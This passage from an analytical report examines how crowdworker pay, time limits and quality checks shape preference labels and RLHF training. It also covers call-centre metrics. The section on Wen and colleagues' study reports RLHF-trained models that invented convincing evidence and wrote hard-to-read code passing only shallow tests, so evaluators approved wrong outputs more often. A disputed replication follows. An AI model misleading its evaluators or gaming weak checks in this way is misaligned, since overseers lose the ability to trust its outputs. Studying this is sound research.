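*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) provides one of the clearest comparisons of payment schemes. Workers looked for planets in graphs of a star's brightness, drawing a box around each dip they thought was a transit, the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. The researchers had added artificial transits to real telescope data so that they could score the answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to earn about 3.3 cents per graph, 8 cents per minute or 2 cents per box. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy, and all three groups averaged around $5 an hour.

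| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were right | Transits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Workers paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph, and were more accurate on both measures. On difficult graphs, where the dip was faint enough to be lost in the noise, workers paid per graph found fewer transits than any other group, including unpaid volunteers who had searched the same graphs.

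The per-graph and per-minute groups drew almost the same number of marks. Hurrying made the marks less accurate but did not make workers more or less inclined to report a planet, so the extra errors look mostly like label noise. Paying per mark produced label bias towards the answer that earned money. Workers paid this way drew about 40% more marks than the per-minute group, and more of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues had suspected before the experiment that a worker on this scheme might "subconsciously 'see' more transits" without being dishonest.

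In the planet task, workers saved little time by choosing one answer over the other, since drawing a box takes seconds. With a pair like the lisinopril answers, a rater on piece rates can earn more by choosing the one that looks right at a glance, just as the planet hunters could earn more by making a mark. This is an inference from the planet task, and the experiment did not test preference labels.

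None of the groups behaved as badly as pure self-interest would suggest. Mao and colleagues had blocked the crudest tricks by requiring at least five seconds per graph and allowing at most eight marks. But many workers also said they had stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work, in some cases because they feared rejection.

### More pay, and pay for accuracy

In an experiment that Mao and colleagues review, Mason and Watts (2009) offered Mechanical Turk workers different amounts per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Workers who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better. They also thought the work was worth more, so the extra money gave them no extra motivation. Changing the payment scheme had more effect than raising the rate. Workers put in more effort when they were paid only for finishing a whole bundle of tasks.

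Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that extra pay improves quality under some conditions. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes, for base pay of 50 cents. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus. An unconditional extra dollar had the same effect, but it brought the total cost to $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus.

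The researchers also promised some workers the base payment if they found just one mistake. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without that promise. Ho and colleagues infer that people on flat pay already guess how good their work must be to avoid rejection, and work to that standard. This guess may also explain why extra pay improved quality here but not for Mason and Watts. In the earlier experiments, the tasks were easy or the instructions gave workers a clearer idea of what the requester expected.

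In further experiments, bonuses had almost no effect when they were 5 cents or when workers had to find everything their colleagues had found to earn them. Bonuses also worked only on tasks where trying harder helps. They had little or no effect when workers copied out handwriting, probably because workers already got 95% of the words right. They also had no effect on the transcription of heavily accented speech, where workers got only 75% of the words right but seem to have reached the limit of what they could hear. Similarly, a bonus might persuade a rater with no medical training to read all three paragraphs about lisinopril, but if she isn't allowed to look anything up, she still won't know whether the dose is correct.

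Instructions can affect crowdworkers' answers more than pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people labelled 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not to a wheelchair user. One group received detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail. A second received incomplete rules, and a third received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half the participants could also earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct.

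People with the full rules labelled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 74.9% for people with the general standard. A bonus raised overall accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but its effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. Participants also spent 15% longer on each image with the full rules than with the general standard, and 27% longer with a bonus than without one.

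The comparison favours the rules more than it should, because one of the researchers used the same rules to write the answer key. A participant given only the general standard would have lost a mark for judging that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, even if that judgement was correct. Clear rules reliably bring raters closer to what the rule-writer wants, but whether that also helps the wheelchair user depends on the rules.

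### When a time limit does no harm

Some deadlines improve crowdworkers' answers. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) studied workers who judge whether a document is relevant to a search topic, a common way of testing search engines. They compared the workers' judgements with those of professional editors and found that time limits reduced the cost and improved the overall quality. Quality was best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds for each document. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (2017), which is based partly on the same work, supports the result with four experiments and offers strategies for choosing the limit.

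A deadline might help by keeping a worker's attention on the page. It can be harmless if the worker has time to see most of what matters, as is often the case when judging whether a document is about a given topic. Much shorter limits leave too little time even to look. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) tested image classification with pictures that vanished after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, cites that work as evidence that strict viewing limits reduce performance.

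Ho and colleagues suggest a test that can also help set a deadline. A requester gives the task to a few workers on fixed pay and plots the time each one takes against the quality of their work. In the proofreading task, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they took. In the handwriting and speech tasks, workers who took longer did no better, so a moderate time limit would probably have done little harm to quality. The test shows only a correlation, since conscientious people may both take longer and do better for other reasons.

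An average can also hide errors in the cases where time matters most. A 30-second limit may be ample for 95 out of 100 comparisons but far too short for the five that involve a drug dose. The requester would see almost no change in average quality, even though the errors could harm patients. None of these experiments put a deadline on people comparing two AI answers, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown.

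### Checking a label that has no right answer

A vendor that wants to pay for careful preference labels has to be able to recognise them. If raters are labelling photographs of doorways, the vendor can check each label against an answer key. But when raters choose between two chatbot answers, careful people may disagree because they want different things, so a surprising label is not necessarily careless. The developer also cannot judge a rater by how well the finished model performs, because training combines labels from many people and often from other AI systems.

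Vendors usually ask an expert or a senior rater to label some of the same comparisons and count the matches. Liu and colleagues show why this works badly. If careless labels are coin flips, as their model assumes, the chance that a label matches the expert's is

½ × (1 + c × careful share), where c = 4 × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½).

Here p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both are 73%, as for the unpressured support agents in the router example, c is 0.21. A fully careful rater matches the expert 60.6% of the time, and one who flips a coin for a fifth of the labels matches 58.5% of the time. On comparisons like these, an expert would have to check about 5,800 labels to tell the two raters apart with less than a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

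Real datasets also contain easier comparisons. Liu and colleagues calculated how well the best possible expert check could perform on four of them. On three, the check would need roughly 100 to 500 labels to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level, even if the expert knew exactly how the whole population would vote. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the vendor would pay experts to redo a large part of the work. Liu and colleagues point out that the vendor could then hire the experts to do the labelling, but would still need a way to check them.

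They propose a self-consistency check instead. The vendor shows a rater some comparisons twice and counts how often the two labels match. The same formula applies, except that c now depends only on how often a careful person changes her mind. In their simulations c is 0.98, so a fully careful rater gives the same label twice 99% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin for a fifth of the labels does so 89% of the time. About 60 repeated comparisons are enough to distinguish the two. The check needs no expert, and a rater with unusual but settled opinions passes it.

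When a vendor pays raters for giving the same answer to a repeated comparison, careful raters have an advantage only if careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the shorter answer, or always picks the one with a table, will make the same choice both times and score 100%. A careful rater will score slightly lower, because she may well change her mind when two answers seem almost equally good. Paying for self-consistency therefore discourages random choices but encourages simple rules, and the quickest rules to apply rely on appearance.

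### What gold questions catch

Gold questions avoid this problem if the vendor has a trustworthy answer and raters cannot tell which questions are the test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets out both conditions and a way to meet them. A reward model scores the comparisons awaiting labels, and the vendor picks the ones the model is most certain about as gold questions. Experts can then check the selection. The questions look like the rest of the work because they come from the same pool. Among the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets tested.

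The researchers tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both gold questions right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. People who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining comparisons, and people who failed were right on 81.1%. For the other 45, the gold questions contained an explicit instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys. In that group, people who passed were right on 90.3% of the remaining comparisons, and people who failed were right on 83.3%.

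Passing the disguised questions was thus a sign of careful work elsewhere, and perhaps a better sign than following an instruction, though the difference is small for groups of this size. The experiment cannot show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

The accompanying theory explains why raters offered a bonus for passing may take less care than the vendor expects. If the vendor adds gold questions, whose answers it already knows, the test measures care more precisely, and a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass. She can then take slightly less care and still be almost certain of the bonus. Unless the vendor raises the pass mark, raters who understand the test will move towards the lowest standard that passes.

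Gold questions have clear answers, which also limits the kinds of error they can reveal. In the Prolific experiment, a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99% on both gold questions. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a gap of at least 9.2 between the two answers. In the router example, time pressure reduced the gap by 1.6, enough to make most support agents choose the worse reply. The same reduction would leave a gap of 7.6 on these gold questions, and a rater under pressure would still get each one right about 99.95% of the time. She could have a nearly perfect record on the gold questions while choosing the convenient answer in most of the close comparisons.

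A vendor could write harder gold questions in which the neat, quick answer is wrong, such as a pair of answers about lisinopril where only the longer one mentions kidney disease. A specialist would need ten minutes to check each question, but only once, and the vendor could then use it for hundreds of raters. Selecting questions by a reward model's certainty would tend to miss such pairs. If earlier raters favoured neat answers, the model may even choose the neat answer with high certainty.

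### Agreement and peer prediction

Agreement with other raters is cheap to measure because the vendor needs only their labels. James reviews the many statistics for it, of which Cohen's kappa is among the most common. Kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement does not remove shared bias. Suppose that A is the better answer in every pair and appears on the left half the time, so two raters who always guessed would agree on 50% of pairs. Careful raters who each choose A 73% of the time agree on 61% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.21. Now suppose a severe deadline makes raters choose the quick answer, B, 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of pairs, and kappa rises to 0.64, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement. Kappa is three times as high for the hurried raters,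 even though they usually choose the worse answer. James warns that tight deadlines can lead to superficial judgements, "potentially inflating agreement for the wrong reasons".

Paying people to agree can improve their work. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk, from reminders to do the right thing to penalties for inaccuracy. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) reports that two of the schemes each added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. One penalised workers who disagreed with other workers. The other, called Bayesian truth serum, asked workers to predict how others would answer and rewarded answers that were more common than predicted.

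That result makes sense if a worker expects her peers to answer correctly, because she then has to work out the right answer to match them. If she expects them to hurry, the best way to match them is to guess what a hurried person would choose.

Bayesian truth serum is one form of peer prediction, a family of payment methods for questions with no answer key. The vendor compares each rater's answers with other people's and sets the payments so that she earns the most by answering honestly if the others do too. One design, by the computer scientists Dasgupta and Ghosh, pays a rater when her answer matches another rater's on the same comparison, and deducts money when her answer to one comparison matches the other rater's answer to an unrelated one. The deduction removes the reward for giving the same answer every time.

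Suppose the payment and the charge are both 10 cents. Careful raters find the better answer 80% of the time, and each answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Two careful raters match on 68% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns an average of 10 × (0.68 − 0.50) = 1.8 cents per comparison. Suppose also that the answer that is quicker to read is the better one half the time. A rater's average earnings per comparison are then as follows.

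| What the rater does | If the others are careful | If the others pick the quicker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 1.8 cents | 0 cents |
| Always picks the left answer | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| Picks the quicker answer to read | 0 cents | 5 cents |

The payment works as intended while most raters are careful, because no other strategy in the table then earns anything. But when everyone picks the quicker answer, they match on every shared comparison and only half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 5 cents, nearly three times what careful raters earn, for less effort. A lone careful rater among them earns nothing. Raters don't need to agree on this rule in secret, because the same countdown and the same visible tables can lead them all to it.

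Self-consistency, agreement and peer prediction use only the raters' own labels, so they cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. To find one, the vendor needs outside information, such as a researched answer or a report of what happened to the patient.

### Per-task, hourly and cost-plus pay

Vendors also have to decide how to pay for labels they never check. Mercor, which charges by the hour, recommends hourly rather than per-task pay, at least at the start of a project. Its advice to clients is partly a sales argument and includes no measurements of quality under either scheme, but it describes the incentives from the vendor's side.

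When the client pays a fixed price per task, the vendor keeps whatever it does not spend. Mercor says this gives vendors a reason to hire the cheapest labour, review as little as possible and keep quiet about how they manage the work. Raters who also earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to skip long or difficult ones. The client may then receive a dataset with too many easy examples, even if every label is accurate. The client and vendor also have to agree a new price whenever the instructions change, which Mercor says can take weeks.

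Mao and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much more clients pay when workers are paid by time and can work more slowly. At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than under per-graph pay. Workers paid by the minute found about four more of every hundred transits, and a higher share of their marks were correct. But they were inactive for 15% of their time, compared with 10% under per-graph pay, so some of the extra money paid for inactive time.

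Mercor combines hourly pay with a cost-plus contract, in which the client and vendor agree on the rater's pay and the vendor adds a fixed percentage. The vendor has no reason to cut wages, because that would reduce its fee, but as Mercor acknowledges, it has a reason to supply more expensive people than the work requires. It also earns more if the work takes longer, at least until the client objects.

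To control the cost of slow work, Mercor advises clients to track each rater's time efficiency and manage "obvious outliers". This can turn hourly pay back into a speed target. If a rater spends ten minutes checking a dose when her colleagues spend two, her manager has to find out why before deciding whether she is slow or careful. Mercor also describes mixed schemes, such as hourly pay with a bonus per task or a limit on the paid time for each task. It warns that bonuses can encourage rushing and that limits discourage raters from taking on complex work. A rater who exceeds the limit is in the same position as the Telus reviewer who spent ten minutes on a video and was paid for five.

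James recommends setting fair hourly rates from observed completion times, avoiding tight time limits and paying more for harder items. But if the observed workers were hurrying to keep their jobs, workers under the new scheme will have to hurry too to earn the intended hourly rate. The vendor should therefore first measure how long the task takes without a target.

### Raters who ask a language model

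According to Andrew Lauzon, GlobalLogic raters had instructions to ask Gemini about things they did not know. A rater under time pressure can also hand the whole task to a language model by pasting in the two answers, asking which is better and copying the verdict. A worker paid per task who does this in 20 seconds, instead of spending five minutes on the task, can earn many times more per hour.

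The best-known estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models come from writing tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West of the Swiss university EPFL asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30% when workers had no instructions about using models. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made doing so harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste. These figures are dated, because models are now far better and more widely used. They also don't transfer directly to preference labels, which are single clicks and leave no text for researchers to examine.

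The usual checks would do little to stop raters from using language models. A capable model will pass gold questions that another model selected because it was certain of the answers. James notes that models are often more internally consistent than human raters, so checks that repeat a comparison would favour raters who rely on a model. Raters who consult the same model will also agree with each other, so they would do well under peer prediction, as would raters who all pick the quicker answer. Even a vendor that pays bonuses for quality may therefore be rewarding raters for using a language model.

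The resulting labels are not necessarily worse. A current model may be more accurate about lisinopril and kidney disease than a rater with no medical training and five minutes for the task. In the follow-up study, summaries by workers who had been asked not to use a model contained less of the essential information. But the developer still receives a model's output as human feedback, and may treat the raters' agreement as independent support from many people when it came from one model.

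## What do labels from hurried raters teach a language model?

A hurried rater's labels affect patients and customers only if they change how the trained model behaves. To test whether they do, researchers would have to trace the effect of time pressure from the rater's choices to the reward model, and then to the trained model's answers. Most studies cover one of these steps. The best-known experiment that combines RLHF with a time limit put the limit on the people who judged the finished model, not on the people whose labels trained it.

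### Judging a trained model against the clock

In that experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's unit tests, which are automatic checks that it gives the right output for particular inputs.

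The QuALITY model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated judges who had no time limit in an earlier study. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests.

Other people then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

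| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judges with no time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, from the first and last rows, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases. The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on programs when they came from the trained model, so they had not become lazier.

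After training, the QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The researchers did not train the models on the judgments that evaluators made under the time limit, and nobody judged the same outputs without a limit, so the study cannot show how many of the evaluators' mistakes the limit caused. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. Chatbot Arena sets no quota, though Wen and colleagues suspect that its visitors often spend only a minute or so.

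The programming task comes closest to testing hurried checking. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues saw that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they chose the two-test reward to imitate this. They also trained a model rewarded only for passing every test. That model became more accurate, and its wrong programs fooled evaluators far less often. The shallow check therefore produced a more misleading model than the thorough one, although software did the checking in both cases.

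### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the QuALITY experiments. The original code cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model received no passage at all, so it couldn't recognise a right answer either, and training could reward little except answers that sounded right.

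Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the passages missing again, Llama 3.1 learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

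Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long article against every answer. In their view, the reward model represents a rater too rushed to open the source. This is an extreme version of the rater who may not look up the dose of lisinopril, but it is reasonable to study.

The language model also lacked most of the passage. In hurried rating, the model may well have the facts while the rater lacks the time to check them. Wen and colleagues withheld information from both models, and Chandna and colleagues either restored it to both or withheld it from both, so neither team tested that combination on QuALITY. The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and even weaker evidence about quotas.

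### What raters notice first

Evidence about raters' habits is much better. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that readers had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Three crowdworkers from a pool of 300 judged each pair. They rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. Raters would be least likely to read a warning about kidney disease if it came in the last paragraph.

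These workers had no deadline, but they earned a fixed $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so they had some reason to hurry. Workers who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as workers who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. It could also mean that people who skim the same opening lines reach the same verdict. The experiment had no researched answers that could show which explanation is right.

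A confident tone also makes errors harder to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. A separate group's ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness.

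Length is the most studied feature, and raters usually prefer the longer answer. If they only wanted to save reading time, they would prefer the shorter one. The preference fits better with raters who skim and take length as a sign of quality, but it also fits with people who want more detail.

Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, has one of the larger datasets, with more than 12,000 votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes that included features of the answers, such as length. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, so an answer one unit longer on their normalised scale would win 58% of otherwise even contests. The coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions.

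Users also preferred answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Readers can count citations at a glance, but they have to open the cited pages to check whether they support the claim.

People judging answers about scientific research seem more careful with citations. In *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on such answers, users preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and length had a coefficient of only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations from more varied sources, and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. Length still strongly affected which answer won.

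Visitors to these sites choose their own questions and have no quota to meet, so throughput metrics cannot explain their preference for length. Some of that preference seems sincere. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they rewarded. Length mattered more than any other feature, although the survey of priorities had not included it. In their comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. People who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating.

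The size of the effect also depends on the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer answers, and sentiment and politeness had limited influence. None of the three could reliably separate chosen from rejected answers. A developer therefore cannot assume that raters have a large length bias, or that their preference for length is entirely an error. To detect the effect of a deadline, the developer would need to know how much the same raters favour length when they have time to read.

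### Which habits reach the trained model

The evidence that a preference in the labels carries over to a trained model is also clearest for length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Wen and colleagues describe a similar result from Singhal and colleagues, who trained a language model with a reward model based on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Length correlated with votes, and the language model learned to write long answers of lower quality.

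Removing the habit has side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of weakening the link between reward and length made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. The reward models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where length mattered and raters had favoured the longer answer. A patient asking about lisinopril may need all three paragraphs, so a developer who penalised length in general could remove the warning along with the padding.

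The evidence that these labels teach a model to sound confident is weaker. Hosking and colleagues compared several models and found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which its developer trained with RLHF on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than others whose answers received similar quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers, who call their evidence preliminary, did not train a model on the labels they collected.

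Formatting clearly affects reward models, though the studies described here did not test whether the effects carry over to language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several possible biases, including biases towards more paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that changing the length of a correct solution to a school maths problem affected how accurately reward models recognised it. Cancelling a related pattern in the models' internal activity could remove the difference in accuracy. In principle, developers could use such methods without knowing why raters had favoured length.

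A reward model can have a stronger bias than the raters whose labels trained it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) created pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, such as length or style, then compared the choices of preference models with those of people. The models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The researchers also found that some of these features were more common in the training data's chosen answers than in its rejected ones. A reward model can learn such a correlation as a general rule, and so favour a long answer that most people would reject.

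Raters' haste could therefore affect a model more than their individual choices suggest, if it adds even a small correlation that the reward model then exaggerates. But for the same reason, a model's frequent use of tables or bold text is poor evidence that its raters were hurried.

### What a fast click means

Recording how long each label took might help a developer find hurried ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends recording these times and reviewing unusually fast labels, because raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the same kind of data in nearly the opposite way, treating a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, a relationship that psychologists have observed in many experiments.

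Both interpretations can be right. Psychologists often explain choice times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. The evidence moves towards the preferred option at an average speed v, which is higher when the preference is stronger. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold b in either direction. The model predicts that

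chance of choosing the preferred option = σ(2bv)

average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

Suppose a rater's preference between two answers has strength v = 1 and she requires evidence b = 1 before choosing, with time measured in minutes. She chooses the answer she prefers 88% of the time and takes 46 seconds on average. If her preference is twice as strong, so that v = 2, she takes 29 seconds on average and chooses her preferred answer 98% of the time. If her preference instead keeps its original strength but a deadline makes her settle for less evidence, lowering b to 0.755, she chooses her preferred answer only 82% of the time. She again takes 29 seconds on average, so the developer sees the same average time for the stronger preference and the deadline.

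In this simple version, hurrying produces label noise. The rater makes more mistakes but still chooses her preferred answer more often than not, because the evidence favours the same answer throughout. With real answers, the evidence can change direction. If B's neat table sways her at once and A's warning about kidney disease does so only later, stopping early can reverse her choice and so produce label bias.

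In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model to estimate a group's average preference from anonymous choices and how long each choice took. The choices alone are not always enough to estimate that average. The method worked on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times, but they did not test it on chatbot answers. They note that the standard datasets for training language models do not record response times.

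Echenique and colleagues' main method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which would not hold if some raters had stricter quotas than others. The method gives the most weight to the fastest choices, so labels from the most pressured raters could count most, even if those raters chose quickly because they were rushed rather than because they had strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments for different thresholds, but a developer would first need to know that the raters' thresholds differed.

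### Comparing a rater with herself

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares each rater's response times only with her own. Suppose a rater takes 10 seconds to choose A over B and 40 seconds to choose C over D. ResponseRank trains the reward model to score A and B further apart than C and D, while still learning which answer she chose in each pair. It uses only the order of her times, so her general reading speed makes no difference. The developer can also group comparisons by other things that affect speed, such as text length or work session.

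In simulations, where Kaufmann and colleagues knew the true preferences, ResponseRank matched the usual Bradley–Terry method with 61 to 83% as much data. They also tested real response times from MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels for each comparison, from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. These times did not improve the reward model, even though the researchers compared each worker's times only with that worker's other times and accounted for text length. They suggest this may be because workers also had to give reasons and answer other questions, which added to the recorded time.

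ResponseRank did better when it measured the strength of a preference by how many of the four workers agreed. This improved the reward model's score by 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models recognise better answers. It also matched the usual method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But if a shared deadline leads all four workers to choose the neat table, their agreement would train the reward model to prefer it by an especially wide margin.

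Comparing a rater's response times only with her own removes lasting differences in speed between raters, but not changes in how careful she is. If she falls behind her quota in the afternoon and starts clicking without reading, ResponseRank would treat those clicks as her strongest preferences. Grouping the comparisons by session would help only if the pressure stayed about the same throughout each session. A response time is more informative when the developer also knows the deadline, how much the rater had read and how close she was to missing her target.

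### The missing experiment

No known public study has randomly assigned raters different quotas or deadlines, trained a model on each group's labels and compared the resulting models. There is therefore no direct evidence that throughput metrics change a trained language model's behaviour, or by how much. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that difficult working conditions might bias preference labels, also say that the size of the effect in real RLHF systems remains to be measured.

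It is hard to answer this question with existing datasets, which, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, usually lack information about workload, breaks and time on task. Even if a dataset included deadlines, vendors might give shorter ones to easier tasks or less experienced raters, so a difference between the labels could come from the task or the rater rather than the deadline. Studies that add random errors to labels do not answer the question either, because they do not test the effect of label bias.

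*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the nearest published experiment, which varied raters' training rather than their deadlines. Researchers taught different groups different ways to compare examples of behaviour in a task with a known goal. One group learned to judge each example by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour, while a control group received no such instruction. The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's preferences and checked how well a system guided by it would perform. Reward functions learned from the regret group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did.

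This shows that changing how people approach the rating task can change their labels and, as a result, the behaviour a system learns. It does not show that a deadline would have a similar effect, or that an effect found in a small task would persist in the much larger training process of a modern chatbot. The case that quotas harm trained models still depends on combining separate findings: incentives can change raters' work, raters respond to features they can judge quickly, and RLHF can amplify a preference in their labels. Each finding comes from different people doing different tasks, and nobody has yet measured how much of a quota's effect on raters would reach the trained model.

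## What happens when support agents train the assistant they work with?

In customer service, nearly the whole process, from quota to trained model, takes place in one workplace. Support agents read replies suggested by agent-assist software while working to speed and quality targets. The records of that work can become training data for the next version of the software.

### Three measures and how to meet them

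*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) lists average handle time, resolution rate and net promoter score as standard measures in the industry. The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the support agent solves the problem. The net promoter score comes from a survey of randomly chosen customers and is the percentage who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. An agent can score well on each of these measures without helping the customer.

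Support agents can shorten their average call by hanging up on customers. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) studied a year of records from a small Israeli bank's call centre in 1999. From January to October, 7% of the calls that support agents answered lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that in most of these calls, support agents had cut customers off to get extra rest. After the bank took steps to stop this, the share fell to 2%. Brown and colleagues add that the practice is not uncommon, and often results from incentives that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. If calls normally last four minutes, a support agent who hangs up on five callers in every hundred after five seconds cuts her average to 3 minutes 48 seconds.

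Quick answers that sound reasonable are much harder for a manager to find than ten-second calls, which a simple search turns up. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued the student-loan company Navient. The CFPB said Navient paid customer service staff partly on average call time. Borrowers who could not keep up their payments had two main options. An income-driven repayment plan could cut the monthly payment, sometimes to zero, and the government would cover unpaid interest on some loans for up to three years. But it required an application with tax documents, and sometimes several long conversations. Forbearance, a pause in payments while interest keeps accumulating, often took only minutes by phone.

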